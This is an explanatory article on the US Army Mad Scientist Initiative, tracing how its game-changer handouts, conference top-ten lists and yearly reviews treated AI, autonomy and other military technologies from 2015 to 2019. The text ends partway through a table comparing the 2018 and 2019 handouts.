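# The US Army Mad Scientist Initiative's lists of game-changing technologies and its yearly takeaways

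## What Mad Scientist is and what kinds of list it publishes

The Mad Scientist Initiative is a small United States Army team that collects outside views on future technology and war. It belongs to the intelligence staff (G-2) of the command that trains soldiers and writes doctrine. That command was Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) until 2025, when the Transformation and Training Command (T2COM) succeeded it. The team studies the operational environment, the Army's term for the conditions, actors and technologies that its forces will meet in a given period, often decades away.

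The team condenses what it hears into short public lists: a two-page handout of "potential game changers", "top ten" takeaways from conferences, and reviews of a year's work. Artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy, a machine's ability to carry out a task without continuous human direction, recur in them. But the lists don't rank AI against missiles or satellites by any stated rule. Readers need to know how the team makes the lists and what kind of statements they contain to follow the Army's view of AI through them.

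### Origin and staff

The Army ran a first program under the same name from 2000 to 2010, then ended it because of the continual deployments to Afghanistan and Iraq, according to GovCIO Media's early 2018 profile *Who Are the Army's Mad Scientists?* By 2014 TRADOC was turning back to longer-range questions, and in 2015 it relaunched the initiative. In *Army Uses Mad Scientist Gathering to Explore Emerging Technologies* (Lee, 2019), the director, Lee Grubbs, attributed the relaunch to the Army's shift from counterinsurgency to large-scale operations. New technology is a greater concern when the expected enemy is a state with its own laboratories than when it is an insurgency.

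Mad Scientist was also supposed to correct for organizations' tendency to plan for what has happened before. The Association of the United States Army wrote in May 2016 that the Army needed unfamiliar partners to overcome blind spots and groupthink. The association borrowed the term "black swans" from the statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who uses it for events that look improbable beforehand and have outsized effects. A 2016 military news item, DVIDS's *Carderock's Mad Scientist tells Army culture affects future*, describes the initiative's name as a hook to attract big thinkers.

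The team had five people in early 2018, a mix of civil servants and contractors. Grubbs, a retired military intelligence officer, called it "connective tissue" between the Army and a much larger circle of outside experts. He was still the director in December 2024, when *Army Mad Scientist Initiative advances goal to assess, analyze the operational environment* (Melling, 2024) reported on a conference he opened. This continuity makes a change of director a less likely explanation for changes in emphasis between lists from different years.

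### Where the material comes from

Conferences supply most of the top-ten lists. In 2016 the team held about three a year, each lasting two days and usually co-hosted by a university. It invited about 125 people to each one, GovCIO Media reported, and streamed the sessions, which were unclassified, to an average of 500 more. The themes come partly from the team's network and partly from the Army, and work on a theme can start long before the conference. In 2017, for example, the Army asked the team how Army bases would support a conflict between 2030 and 2050. The team used smart cities as an analogy, brought in engineers and security experts, asked the public for ideas, and held a conference on future installations in June 2018. Grubbs expected the year's work to produce a framework for investing in bases.

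The Army Mad Scientist Initiative runs crowdsourcing exercises between conferences. In October 2018 it asked what AI might do on a future battlefield, beyond the much-discussed question of lethal autonomous weapons. It counted about 115 participants from military units, government agencies, technology companies and universities, and sorted their answers into takeaways for the whole battlefield and ideas on three subjects that matched wargames the Army was about to run: reconnaissance, logistics, and command and control. The initiative's *What Will Change and What Will Drive It* (2019), another call for submissions, asked for nonfiction of up to 1,000 words on the years to 2035 and listed "Game Changers" among ten suggested topics.

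The team also draws on sources an intelligence staff might be expected to ignore. *Mad Scientist initiative helps illustrate 'realm of the possible'* (Suits, 2019) mentions science fiction, cinema and social media alongside laboratory reports and white papers, and describes writing competitions in which entrants invent possible futures for Army programs.

Much of this appears on the team's blog, the Mad Scientist Laboratory, which started in late 2017. The blog carries guest posts and the team's own summaries, and Grubbs wanted contributors who disagreed with the team. The Army Mad Scientist Initiative's podcast, *The Convergence*, adds interviews chosen for "divergent viewpoints" and has at least 115 episodes. Its title is the team's word for technologies that have a larger effect together than each has alone. The team also ran a monthly online speaker series in its early years and began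 a new one in April 2026, whose first session was on preparing for "black swan" technologies, according to Small Wars Journal's *Army Mad Scientist Laboratory Launches New Virtual Speaker Series* (2026).

A handful of staff condense two days of talks into ten paragraphs, and the contributors either accepted an invitation or volunteered. The lists are therefore best read as an edited digest of what interested outsiders told the Army, not as a survey of expert opinion or official Army policy.

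### The three kinds of list

The first kind of list is the game-changers handout. The Army Mad Scientist Initiative's *Potential Game Changers*, dated 8 May 2018, has about twenty entries on two pages, under headings such as Robotics, Space and Missiles. Most entries are a few short phrases about what a technology could do and where it is vulnerable. A second version, dated 25 July 2019, has the same format. Neither version numbers its entries or gives probabilities for them.

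Neither version defines "game changer", but a later Army document, TRADOC Pamphlet 525-92 (October 2019), defines it for two periods. For the years to 2035, game changers are "evolutionary" technologies that, if matured and fielded, can give a decisive edge over an adversary unable to match them. For the years to 2050, they are "revolutionary" technologies, and the pamphlet adds that the advantage will probably be temporary. A technology can therefore be a game changer without being new, and the list includes long-range artillery and chemical weapons.

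Top-ten lists are numbered and come out soon after a conference. The newspaper Army Times summarized a typical one, from the June 2018 installations conference, in *Top 10 takeaways for the future of Army installations* (2018). The list opens with the tension between openness and security on a heavily connected base, then covers access, sensors, aging infrastructure and virtual training. AI appears by name once, in the seventh item, alongside drones and facial recognition. This is weak evidence of how much the team cared about AI in mid-2018, because the conference was about bases.

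A year-end review covers a calendar or fiscal year. In a notice of 30 January 2018, the U.S. Army (2018) reviewed a 2017 program of three major conferences and two crowdsourcing exercises, giving each conference a sentence or so of "key topics and themes". The entry for a conference called "The Enemy after Next", for instance, is essentially a forecast that the next fight will pit electrons against electrons and the one after that AI against AI. Such reviews are more condensed than the top-ten lists. They are also partly advertisements, since the notice explains why the program matters to the Army.

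### Who was meant to use them

The team had particular readers in mind from the start. *Insights from 2015 Mad Scientist Conferences*, a December 2015 paper from TRADOC G-2, says the insights it lists were meant to feed the Army's concepts, the documents that set out how it expects to fight in future. They were also meant to help TRADOC's commanding general with the yearly duty of recommending science and technology priorities to the Army Staff and to the assistant secretary in charge of acquisition. Wargamers were a third audience, as the sorting of the 2018 AI exercise shows.

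How far these readers used the material is harder to establish. According to the U.S. Army notice, the 2017 conferences helped develop the Army's Robotics and Autonomy Strategy and the Multi-Domain Battle concept, an idea for fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace at once. A table in the AUSA paper matches each early conference with a strategy or office that it "informed". But TRADOC itself supplied the table's information, the paper ends with a plea for steady funding, and "informed" could describe either a large influence or a very small one.

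Pamphlet 525-92 offers better evidence, because its footnotes cite papers and talks from the 2016 Mad Scientist conference in passages on cities, human enhancement and quantum computing. Its box of game changers to 2035 also shares wording with the handout, including the line that more than 40 countries are developing military robots with some autonomy. The overlap shows that these phrases were used outside the conference, but it doesn't prove that the handout came first, since the same intelligence staff was responsible for both texts. The handout's public audience looks modest. A copy posted in January 2019 had been downloaded 555 times from the team's file page, the Army Mad Scientist Initiative's *Articles of Interest*, compared with 1,924 times for an anthology from the blog.

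### Describing the future without predicting it

The lists give no probabilities, which may seem odd if they were supposed to guide spending. Part of the reason is an instruction from General David Perkins, who commanded TRADOC when the team held a conference at Georgetown University in August 2016 to describe the strategic security environment of 2050. Sheftick (2016) reported in *'Mad scientists' consider the security environment of 2050* that Perkins complained of "a preoccupation with trying to predict the future" and told the group to describe it instead.

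Perkins called this a significant nuance. For him, describing the future meant understanding the environment broadly and knowing which variables are changing, without "hardwiring" a solution. He thought prediction was dangerous because an army settles on one answer and the enemy then adapts to it. He gave the example of targeting. American forces had become the best in the world at it, so their enemies gave up uniforms and large formations, hid among the population and went underground. A forecast that American targeting would keep improving could have been quite accurate and still have missed this adaptation.

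The team's later Pamphlet 525-92 also says in its foreword that it does not try to predict the future. Matt Santaspirt, an intelligence representative at Army Futures Command, told Suits in 2019 that the team offers "a range of possibilities" and that the goal is "to be less wrong than our adversary."

Because of this aim, a technology may be on a list either because the team thinks it likely or because it would matter enormously if it came, and readers can't tell which from the list. Given the interest in black swans, some entries may be there because they are unlikely. The approach suits wargamers, who need a spread of conditions to test a force against. It is much less useful to an official with a fixed research budget, who has to choose among twenty entries with no help in telling the probable from the merely possible. The lists are also hard to grade afterwards, because describing a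 possibility that never arrives is not strictly a mistake.

In practice, the Army didn't keep to the distinction. The handout states flatly that converging technologies "will create exponential change". Pamphlet 525-92 has a heading that begins "Forecasting the future", and it says China will likely overtake Russia as the most capable threat around 2030. Some of the lists' contents are therefore effectively predictions, but they lack the probabilities needed to score them.

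### Measuring prominence

The lists have no ranks or probabilities, so readers have to infer AI's importance from its prominence. Three rough measures of prominence are an item's position in the list, the length of its entry, and the number of entries that mention it.

An item's position can indicate its importance only in a numbered list, and even there it is weak evidence, because the team gives no rule for the order. Soldier Systems Daily's *Top 10 Takeaways from US Army's Mad Scientist Initiative Meeting* reprinted in full the list from an April 2019 conference in Austin. The list's first three items cover AI and autonomy. When Suits summarized the same conference for the Army's own news service a few weeks later, the three findings in the summary were items two, four and ten. This is only one reporter's choice, but it suggests that a reader inside the Army didn't take number one to mean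 most important. The installations list also suggests that the order isn't a ranking by importance, because its tenth item is "low-hanging fruit", the fixes that the Army could make most easily.

The handout does not rank its entries, so the natural measure of emphasis is length. In the 2018 version, the AI entry runs to 34 words and the synthetic biology entry to nearly 60. Some of the extra words concern crop yields, however, so the difference partly reflects how many subtopics the entry covers. An unfamiliar technology may also need more explanation than a familiar one such as a cannon. Comparing the length of the same entry across the two versions is more informative, because both have the same format and two-page limit.

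Counting the entries that name a subject avoids the problem of order, but the result depends heavily on what one counts. In the Austin list, three of the ten items mention AI by name. The total rises to four if autonomy is included, five with unmanned systems, and six with the algorithms that are supposed to detect false information. A count can also miss a subject that is part of other entries. Pamphlet 525-92 suggests that AI "may be the most disruptive technology of our time", but its box of game changers to 2035 has no entry for AI. The box does list swarms, robots and computing, all of which would involve AI.

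The choice of theme distorts all three measures. AI was on the program at Austin but was a side issue at the installations conference, so comparing the two lists would mostly measure the difference between the programs. A fall in prominence is also ambiguous. Grubbs told GovCIO Media that the "sweet spot" for Mad Scientist was to be early in thinking about a trend. If the team kept to that, a subject might slip down the lists because the Army had lost interest in it, or because the Army had taken it up and no longer needed an introduction to it.

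## From computing power to the first game-changers handout, 2015 to May 2018

### The insights of 2015

The relaunched initiative held two conferences in 2015. The first, with Georgetown University in April, covered how the United States could keep a technological lead over adversaries who were catching up. The second, in October, covered soldiers' physical and mental abilities, which the Army calls the human dimension. In December TRADOC G-2 condensed the two conferences into seven insights, none of which was about AI or robots.

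Computing power comes first because almost every other technology depends on it. TRADOC G-2 thought the Army could gain an advantage by investing in quantum computing, building a "tactical Internet of Things" out of networked battlefield devices, and using "machine to machine learning", the paper's closest reference to AI, to get relevant information to the people who need it.

The second insight is that human performance enhancement "is a potential game changer", a label the paper gives to no other technology. The October insights suggest what TRADOC G-2 had in mind. The Army might recruit the soldier of 2025 like a world-class athlete, then develop that soldier with tailored diets, "smart drugs" and specialized games. Soldiers might practice thinking as a team in "Brain Gymnasiums". Robotics appears only as one component of the soldier's sensor network, and algorithms only as an aid to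 recruiting and training.

Autonomy did come up at these conferences from the start, however. *Mad Scientist Initiative* (U.S. Army War College, 2018) reprints a July 2016 notice (U.S. Army, 2016) that gives the themes of the first three events. Those of the April 2015 conference include "autonomous vs. unmanned" (a remotely controlled drone is unmanned but not autonomous) and "sentient data", which reappeared in the handout three years later. The third event, on megacities, covered "hot zone robotics". But autonomy isn't among the seven insights condensed from the conferences, perhaps because TRADOC G-2 regarded it as one use of computing power among many.

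### Robots and AI at Georgia Tech

The Mad Scientist Initiative held a conference devoted to AI and robots at the Georgia Institute of Technology on 7 and 8 March 2017. Grubbs said the team went there because it wanted the leading experts on the subject, according to *Georgia Tech Hosts Mad Scientists for U.S. Army Symposium* (2017), an account from the university's research institute, GTRI. More than 100 people attended, including representatives of NATO and South Korea, and more than 200 watched online at any given time.

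The Army wanted them to help it understand what was technically possible and what the consequences might be. Augustus Fountain, a deputy chief scientist for the Army, told the audience that scientists are great at developing technology but sometimes need a larger community to see its "second and third order impacts".

The agenda, TRADOC's *Robotics, AI, & Autonomy* (2017), covered a broad range of topics. Zsolt Kira of Georgia Tech spoke on machine learning for perception, or software that interprets sensor data, and his colleague Charles Pippin spoke on drone swarms. Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University covered AI and translation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed unmanned and autonomous systems, and Gary Ackerman of the University of Maryland discussed how non-state actors use new technology. In a talk titled "Death of the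 White Paper", the writer August Cole argued for using science fiction, games and film to prepare for war. During the breaks, visitors could inspect autonomous vehicles in a robot "petting zoo". Georgia Tech's projects included a 25-pound helicopter drone that could deliver 65 pounds of cargo.

On the second day the Army released a 30-page strategy on robotic and autonomous systems. *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots* (Kimmons, 2017) reported that under the strategy, foot patrols would have robots to carry their rucksacks and unmanned aircraft overhead to warn of enemy forces by 2025, and autonomous systems would be fully part of the force by 2040. The strategy's five objectives, none of which was about machines choosing targets, were more modest than the talk of exoskeletons and robot swarms might suggest. *Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy*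 (Dvorak, 2017), a set of Army slides from the same month, lists them as better situational awareness, lighter physical and mental loads for soldiers, more efficient supply, easier movement and protection of the force.

Robert Sadowski, the Army's chief roboticist, said at the conference that humans would remain in charge of any decision to kill and that there would be no "unmanned Terminator robots roaming around on the battlefield". Even the self-driving supply convoys that the Army was testing would need soldiers to keep the trucks out of enemy hands. Sadowski was more interested in software, and wanted an "app store" that could send updates to robots in the field. Fountain complained that algorithms lacked funding because they weren't "very sexy", although even the slickest robot doesn't work without them.

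The U.S. Army (2018) credited the 2017 conferences with helping to develop the strategy. But the talks at Georgia Tech can hardly have shaped it, because it came out before that conference was over. The dates are a reason to read "assisted in the development" loosely. The claim could still be true in other ways. The 2016 notice had already credited earlier Mad Scientist events with informing the Army's thinking on robotics, and people like Sadowski could have carried ideas between the two efforts.

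TRADOC's file index, *Robotics, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2017), lists 2,445 downloads for the conference's technical report, more than three times as many as for any individual talk.

### Two reviews of 2017

The team's other conferences that year considered more ambitious uses of AI than carrying rucksacks. One, held with NASA's Langley Research Center, produced the forecast of a war of AI against AI. In Robinson (2017), *'Mad Scientists' Gather to Prepare Army for Future*, Grubbs described the last, at Georgetown in July, as the capstone of a year's study of Multi-Domain Battle. The team received more than 150 papers beforehand. Mathison Hall, a Marine infantry officer who wrote the winning paper, suggested that there might be a "Human Horizon" on the battlefield, beyond which machines fight only machines. Hall put this 30 to 40 years away, or sooner, according to Army Times'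 *Warfighters will be machines in concept of future battlefield* (2017). The infantry would then become a mixture of special operations and civil affairs troops, doing the work on the ground that still needs people.

Two official reviews of the year appeared within days of each other in January 2018. The U.S. Army's notice summed up the Georgia Tech conference in three claims: everything in the future operational environment will be "smart, connected and self-organizing", AI and humans "must co-evolve", and people teamed with AI will be the best form of general intelligence available to commanders. Its takeaway from the NASA conference was that the strategic advantage will lie in how an army structures and integrates its AI. The Georgetown entry is mostly about biology merging with computing, with people joining the network through wearable and implanted devices.

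The notice also lists two unnamed crowdsourcing exercises. One may have been the Mad Scientist Initiative's *Call for Ideas* (2017), which asked for papers, artwork, videos and games about the soldier of 2050, due by 1 December. It uses the same language of "co-evolution" with AI. The Army said the year's program as a whole had informed science and technology investments and modernization priorities, improved how it imitates enemy forces in training, and supported a strategy on future bases.

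The other review, Small Wars Journal's *Assessing the Operational Environment* (2018), is TRADOC G-2's account of what it learned over the year. It is more useful because it separates observations from expectations. Its tactical lessons come from current wars, where the machines that matter are drones. The Islamic State group dropped grenades from commercial drones near Mosul and Raqqa but did little damage. In Ukraine, a Russian drone carrying a single thermite grenade destroyed an arms depot at Balakleya, which forced 23,000 people to evacuate and cost $1 billion. TRADOC G-2 didn't attribute any of this to AI.

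AI as a weapon in its own right is the subject of the tenth and eleventh of the thirteen strategic lessons, after nuclear weapons, homeland defense and climate change. TRADOC G-2 repeated the forecast of AI against AI there and added that the decisive edge will go to the side with "more autonomous decision-action concurrency", meaning the side whose machines can decide and act at the same time with less waiting for people. This is hard to reconcile with Sadowski's assurances. If speed without human involvement wins wars, an army that keeps a person in every lethal decision is at a disadvantage, and neither review covers how large that disadvantage might be.

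### The handout of 8 May 2018

Four months later the team published the earliest dated version of the game-changers handout. The team called the posted copy "updated", so there was probably an earlier one. The dates on the handout come from *The Operational Environment and the Changing Character of Future Warfare*, a paper that TRADOC had released with the Georgetown conference and that divides the years to 2050 into two eras. The 14 entries on the first page cover the years through 2035, the "Era of Accelerated Human Progress". The six entries on the second page most likely belong to the "Era of Contested Equality", which runs from 2035 to 2050 in the paper's later pamphlet version, TRADOC's *The Operational Environment and the Changing Character of Warfare* (2019).

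The Army Mad Scientist Initiative filled the two pages as follows.

| Page | Entry | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internet of Things | Trillions of linked items, over 100 devices per person; faster targeting; exposure to cyberattack, jamming and power loss |
| 1 | Space | Over 50 nations active; GPS jamming in Ukraine; Chinese anti-satellite missiles |
| 1 | Camouflage, concealment and deception | Thermal paint, decoys, "hyper stealth invisibility" |
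| 1 | Logistics and additive manufacturing | 3D printing near the front, such as a small drone for a specific mission within 24 hours |
| 1 | Robotics | Military robots in 40+ countries; air, ground and sea systems; nano-weapons |
| 1 | Electronic warfare | Radar jammers; radios that combine jamming with cyberattack |
| 1 | Artificial intelligence | Human-agent teaming |
| 1 | Computing | Quantum computing, big data, "digital telepathy", "sentient data" |
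| 1 | Cyber | Networks that configure and protect themselves |
| 1 | Advanced anti-tank and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles | Longer range; faster spread than the defenses against them |
| 1 | Chemical weapons | New agents that defeat detection and protection |
| 1 | Cannon and rocket artillery | Longer range; GPS munitions hardened against interference |
| 1 | Missiles | Greater range; better accuracy from inertial guidance |
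| 1 | Swarms/semi-autonomous | Small, fast, coordinated machines that overwhelm a target |
| 2 | Hyper velocity weapons | Rail guns; gliding vehicles that are harder for missile defenses to stop |
| 2 | Synthetic biology | Crops, medicine, genome editing, microbes that target DNA |
| 2 | Power | Renewables, supercapacitors, wireless charging over long distances |
| 2 | Directed energy weapons | Lasers and microwave weapons |
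| 2 | Energetics | Low-energy nuclear reactions, safer explosives, nanomaterials |
| 2 | Information environment | Sensor data as an aid to understanding and decisions |

The two leading subjects of 2015 are less prominent in the handout. Computing power, which had been the first insight and the basis of everything else, is one of twenty entries. Human enhancement has no entry of its own and appears mainly under synthetic biology, in a brief mention of "super athletes/soldiers" and soldier survivability.

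AI now has an entry, but it covers only human-agent teaming, in which a person and an intelligent system share a physical or mental task and pass parts of it back and forth. For example, the system might watch dozens of sensor feeds while a soldier decides which alert deserves a response. The entry's most likely source is the Georgia Tech conference, whose January summary is similar and also presented teaming as the best use of AI. The entry includes nothing from the NASA conference, such as AI fighting AI or the more autonomous side having an advantage. It also doesn't mention AI's weaknesses, although the entries on robotics and the Internet of Things both list vulnerabilities.

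The second page doesn't name AI. Each technology probably appears only once, in the period when it first makes a difference, since the team can't have believed that AI would stop mattering after 2035, given what TRADOC G-2 had published in January. AI also appears under other headings. The computing entry includes predictive algorithms and "centaur systems", a term from chess for a human and a computer playing as one side. "Sentient data" is data that controls, without human intervention, who can access it. Networks that protect themselves would presumably need some AI too. But the team put AI that cooperates with people under the AI heading and scattered AI that acts independently across other entries, so a reader who looked only at the AI entry would get an oddly gentle impression of AI.

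The robotics entry is harsher. It opens with a count of more than 40 countries developing military robots "with some level of autonomy". The handout gives no source for the number, and "some level" could cover anything from a vehicle that follows the truck ahead to one that selects its own targets. The examples are hunter-killer drone swarms and the Russian Uran, a ground robot for reconnaissance that can carry anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles. The team listed "ethics without man in the loop" as a vulnerability, along with jamming and power supply. A man in the loop is a person who has to approve a machine's action, usually the use of force, before the machine takes it. The phrase could mean that robots without such a person may do terrible things, or that moral objections will hold back an army with robots while its enemies use theirs freely. The two worries call for opposite policies,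 and the handout doesn't make clear which one the team had.

Swarms have their own entry, though the robotics entry also mentions them. The swarm entry describes small machines that coordinate, attack in mass or disperse, and overwhelm the systems they target. Its heading describes them as "semi autonomous", so some human direction remains. Lasers, which the team listed as a weapon against swarms, are on the second page, where their power requirements are described as "currently problematic". If the second page covers the years after 2035, the handout's schedule puts swarms well before one of the main defenses against them.

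Other entries give more engineering detail than the one on AI. A rail gun uses electromagnetic force to fire a projectile at Mach 5 or more. Because it needs no propellant, its ammunition is easier to store and handle and may be cheaper, but the payload has to withstand extreme acceleration. The team listed power, materials and a large infrared signature as limits. The synthetic biology entry includes both higher crop yields and microbes designed to seek out particular DNA. The team noted that such weapons might be acquired by "super-empowered individuals", people who can use technology to do what only states could do before.

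The team also listed low-energy nuclear reactions, better known as cold fusion, under energetics without a caveat. Cold fusion is the claimed production of nuclear energy near room temperature, and most physicists don't accept it. Because the handout gives no probabilities, it presents cold fusion the same way as GPS jamming, which was already in use in Ukraine.

The note on convergence at the foot of the second page forecasts "exponential change". The idea of convergence goes back to the fourth insight of 2015, "Combined technology produces synergy", which made the more modest claim that technologies usually have to be combined to work at all. A networked device, for example, is little use without the network and the cyber protection around it. Exponential change is a much larger claim, and the handout gives no argument for it. The January review has better evidence for convergence in its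 example of a cheap commercial drone and an ordinary grenade combined into a new kind of weapon. The example shows that two things together can do something neither could do alone, but it doesn't show that change is accelerating.

### Readers' comments

The few comments under the posted handout are mostly suggestions. One reader wanted the team to call long-distance wireless charging "power beaming", and another comment proposed camouflage modeled on the cuttlefish. In one brief criticism, a reader pointed to attacks on political will through social media, which had "already significantly disrupted this domain". The handout's information entry is only about using sensor data to make better decisions. This omission is surprising because TRADOC G-2 had put attacks on the national will near the top of its January lessons.

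The most specific comment was about drones that coordinate without central control. The reader thought this would help swarms operate in extreme weather or under radio interference, since there would be no single link for an enemy to cut. A bigger step would be unmanned systems that work out together how to find and engage targets without an operator. "I figured about ten years out now I am thinking seven to eight," the reader wrote. This was one person's guess, with no method behind it, and it concerned something more autonomous than the "semi autonomous" swarms in the handout. Seven to eight years from May 2018 is 2025 or 2026, which is far easier to check than "through 2035".

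## AI moves to the front of the lists, June 2018 to 2019

### AI on the smart base

The team held its conference on future Army bases at Georgia Tech on 19 and 20 June 2018, six weeks after the date on the handout. AI featured more in the program than in the resulting top-ten list. Tressel (2018), in *TRADOC hosts installation technology conference this month*, listed AI first among the trends to be discussed, ahead of big data and social media. In a July notice, the U.S. Army (2018) predicted that analytics and AI would give leaders "faster awareness and decision options".

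The conference was mainly about what happens to a base when everything on it is connected. Richard Kidd, the Army official responsible for installations strategy, told the press that bases "are no longer sanctuaries", according to Army Times. He cited soldiers in South Korea who had received false orders that looked like official documents. Outsiders had also been able to follow troops' movements on and around bases through fitness trackers.

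The first of the ten takeaways, on the tension between openness and security, includes deepfakes, a use of AI that Army Times didn't label as AI. Deepfakes are realistic false video or audio, usually made with machine learning, and the team feared that an enemy would use them to fake statements by leaders. It grouped deepfakes with other "personalized warfare", such as attacks that exploit family data found online or a person's genome. The seventh takeaway, the only one to mention AI by name, was about security technology that would combine information from many sources. The team thought China led the world in this technology.

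The other takeaways have little to do with AI. The team wanted bases to stay open to businesses and universities, and wanted commanders to rehearse attacks on their sensor networks in table-top exercises. It also recommended partnering with private companies to modernize buildings that are sometimes a century old, testing new equipment virtually, adopting a common set of tools for smart bases, and using 5G networks early.

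AI seems to have become less prominent when the team condensed the talks. Three of the 14 session files in the Army Mad Scientist Initiative's *MadSci 2018 Installations of the Future* (2018) have AI, deep learning or autonomous drones in their titles. None of the ten headings listed in DVIDS's *A Day in the Life of a Future Garrison Commander* (2018) mentions any of them. One of the three talks, about autonomous drones for public safety in cities, may be the source of the example in the fifth takeaway, a plan in Louisville, Kentucky, to use drones to help detect gunshots. If so, the drones' autonomy was omitted, at least in Army Times' summary, which presents the plan as one way that sensors and analytics together can improve safety.

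### The crowdsourcing exercise of October 2018

On 10 October the team used its blog and social media to run a crowdsourcing exercise specifically about AI on the future battlefield. This is better evidence of the team's interest in AI than anything in the installations list, although the Army's coming wargames may have prompted the choice of topic.

The Army Mad Scientist Initiative planned to use the roughly 115 participants' ideas in horizon scanning (the routine search for early signs of change) and in planning how the Army would develop AI, as well as in the three wargames.

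When it presented the results, the team mainly stressed that AI has much broader uses than lethal autonomy, which had received a lot of attention for good reason. It expected AI to make war possible "at machine speed" and to disrupt "human-centered battlefield rhythms". For instance, a headquarters may update its plan at a meeting every morning. If the enemy's software can match a new target to a weapon in seconds, the plan may be out of date before the meeting starts. TRADOC G-2 had made a similar argument in January 2018, when it forecast an advantage for the side whose machines wait less for people.

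The broader view still leaves the question of lethal autonomy. An officer may approve every strike, but after software has found the targets to choose from, drawn the map and sent the ammunition forward. The more of these steps AI takes over, the harder it is to tell from the final approval who made the decision.

The exercise is weak evidence of what AI will do. People who follow an Army futures blog and volunteer to answer a question about uses of AI are likely to think that AI has many uses. The team praised the submissions as diverse and rich, but its summary doesn't include how many participants suggested each idea, so readers can't tell a popular suggestion from one person's hunch. The team still recommended the results more than six years later, in the notes to *Generative AI* (2025), an episode of its podcast The Convergence.

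### The Austin top ten

AI reached the top of a numbered list after the conference in Austin on 24 and 25 April 2019. The conference was about the effects of new technologies, individually and in combination, on military operations up to 2050, according to Allen (2020), in *Mad Scientist Conference*. The University of Texas's engineering school and Army Futures Command, which is in charge of modernizing the Army, co-sponsored it. A week later the team posted ten takeaways, which Soldier Systems Daily reprinted. Many of them give advice on developing and buying technology, whereas Perkins had asked in 2016 for a plain description of the future. Futures Command's co-sponsorship may be part of the reason. By then Suits was describing the team as "nested" within both Futures Command and TRADOC.

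The first takeaway is that the Army is having an "Own the Night" moment. The phrase refers to night-vision equipment, which let American soldiers fight in the dark against enemies who couldn't see. The team thought the Army could now "Own Unmanned and Autonomous Warfare" in the same way. Adversaries had spent heavily on anti-tank weapons and on anti-access/area denial, the missiles and sensors meant to keep an opposing force out of a region. The reasoning seems to be that these defenses work best against a limited number of expensive, crewed vehicles, so part of that spending would lose its value if the Army sent uncrewed machines instead.

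The slogan probably came from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who spoke at Austin on AI and future warfare. The Convergence later listed a blog post, "Own the Night", together with a podcast interview with Work. A list of the blog's addresses kept at the University of California, Santa Barbara, numbers that post 28 places after the Austin takeaways, so the team kept using the comparison.

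One weakness of the comparison is that good night-vision equipment was expensive and hard to obtain, which is why the advantage lasted, while small drones are cheap. TRADOC G-2's review of 2017 had already described the Islamic State group dropping grenades from commercial drones, and according to the team's own handout, more than 40 countries were developing military robots. An army could be early in such a field without dominating it. Autonomy did become a priority and, according to Defense News' *Recap* (2026), dominated the Army's 2026 conference in Washington, but that isn't evidence of a lead over adversaries who are also buying unmanned systems.

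After the slogan, the same takeaway describes a more modest idea, a "sweet spot" in human-machine teaming that would improve soldiers' awareness and skill in dense cities. A robot can enter a building first and spare a soldier the risk, but walls may cut its radio link, and then it has to stop or act alone. The team didn't say how much independence the robot should have once the link is lost, the point at which teaming and autonomous warfare start to differ.

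The second takeaway suggested that norms might speed up the development of AI and autonomy. The team observed that uncertainty over what is allowed was delaying this work and making researchers and programmers nervous. If the Department of Defense set the "absolute boundaries" of its policy, people would know how far they could go, and the department could streamline everything from basic research to purchasing. A laboratory that doesn't know whether the Army will ever accept a robot that picks its own targets may also avoid related work that is permitted, such as software that recognizes vehicles.

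In the same paragraph, the team conceded that firm boundaries could also reduce development, and that an adversary who doesn't observe them could build and use what the United States has ruled out. Whether norms help therefore depends on how many projects uncertainty is delaying and how many the rules would forbid. The team estimated neither number. It also didn't consider that a fixed boundary might become outdated in such a fast-changing field, or that an adversary might accept limits too.

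The Army's own news service dropped much of this caution when it reported the finding. The team had written that norms "may accelerate development" and had named the risk. Suits' summary changed this to "a need to set left and right boundaries" and left out the risk. Someone who read only the news story would have mistaken a tentative argument for a firm recommendation.

In the third takeaway, the team argued that AI will give Army units an advantage only if soldiers trust it, and that education is the way to build that trust. It said officers' schools should teach more about AI, robotics and autonomy and introduce critical thinking earlier, so that officers can both use AI to help them make decisions and "understand its limitations and vulnerabilities".

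The proposal's aims can conflict, because thinking critically about AI will sometimes lead an officer to trust it less. The team probably wanted officers to trust AI as much as its performance warrants. An officer who ignores a correct warning from the software loses its benefit, and one who accepts a wrong recommendation may get people killed. But the takeaway is almost entirely about changing the officers. The team didn't mention testing the tools or requiring them to display a confidence estimate, either of which would also help officers know when to rely on them.

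The seventh takeaway supports the first with an argument about cost. Commanders hesitate to send an "exquisite" platform (an advanced and very expensive one) where they might lose it, and the Army can't replace it quickly if they do. In a large war against an equal opponent, replacing losses would be essential. The team concluded that the Army might have to shift toward cheap, even disposable, unmanned systems that it can produce in large numbers. This is a stronger case for unmanned warfare than the night-vision comparison, since it holds even if the enemy has the same machines.

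In the eighth takeaway, the team recommended working with allies to develop AI, autonomous warfare, quantum technology, hypersonic weapons and directed energy. Its model was Europa Clipper, a NASA space mission with international partners. Joint projects would share costs and make the allies' equipment work together. The team didn't connect this with its advice on norms, although allies with different limits on autonomous weapons would have trouble building one together.

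The tenth takeaway returns to deepfakes, which were also on the installations list. The team expected fake news and false data to change information warfare. AI would be used both to produce the fakes and to look for them, and the team called for "increasingly potent algorithms" to detect them and protect the common operational picture, the shared map of friendly and enemy forces that commanders use.

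The remaining takeaways cover crowded orbits and changes to forecasting, purchasing and learning. More than 2,500 pieces of equipment in a single brigade depend on satellites for navigation and timing. The team also wanted the Army to study civilian experience, such as robotic disaster relief at the Fukushima nuclear plant and after Hurricane Harvey, because the Army's own system for collecting lessons left out research by civilian organizations.

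### The handout of 25 July 2019

The Army Mad Scientist Initiative's new version of the game-changers handout is dated three months after Austin. It has the same 20 headings and two-page division as the May 2018 version. The entries on electronic warfare, directed energy, and anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles are almost identical. The team changed the others as follows.

| Entry | Dropped since May 2018 | Added in July 2019 |
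|---|---|---|
| Internet of Things | Over 100 devices per person | 5G; "Internet of Autonomous Things" |
| Space | Over 50 nations active | Over 70 nations active |
| Camouflage, concealment and deception | The label "revolutionary" | "Cloaking" |
| Logistics and additive manufacturing | Printing a drone within 24 hours | Artificial semiconductors; quantum optics for infrared sensors |
| Robotics | Impact on society and employment; hunter-killer drone swarms | "Transfer of responsibility to machines"; legs and dexterity |
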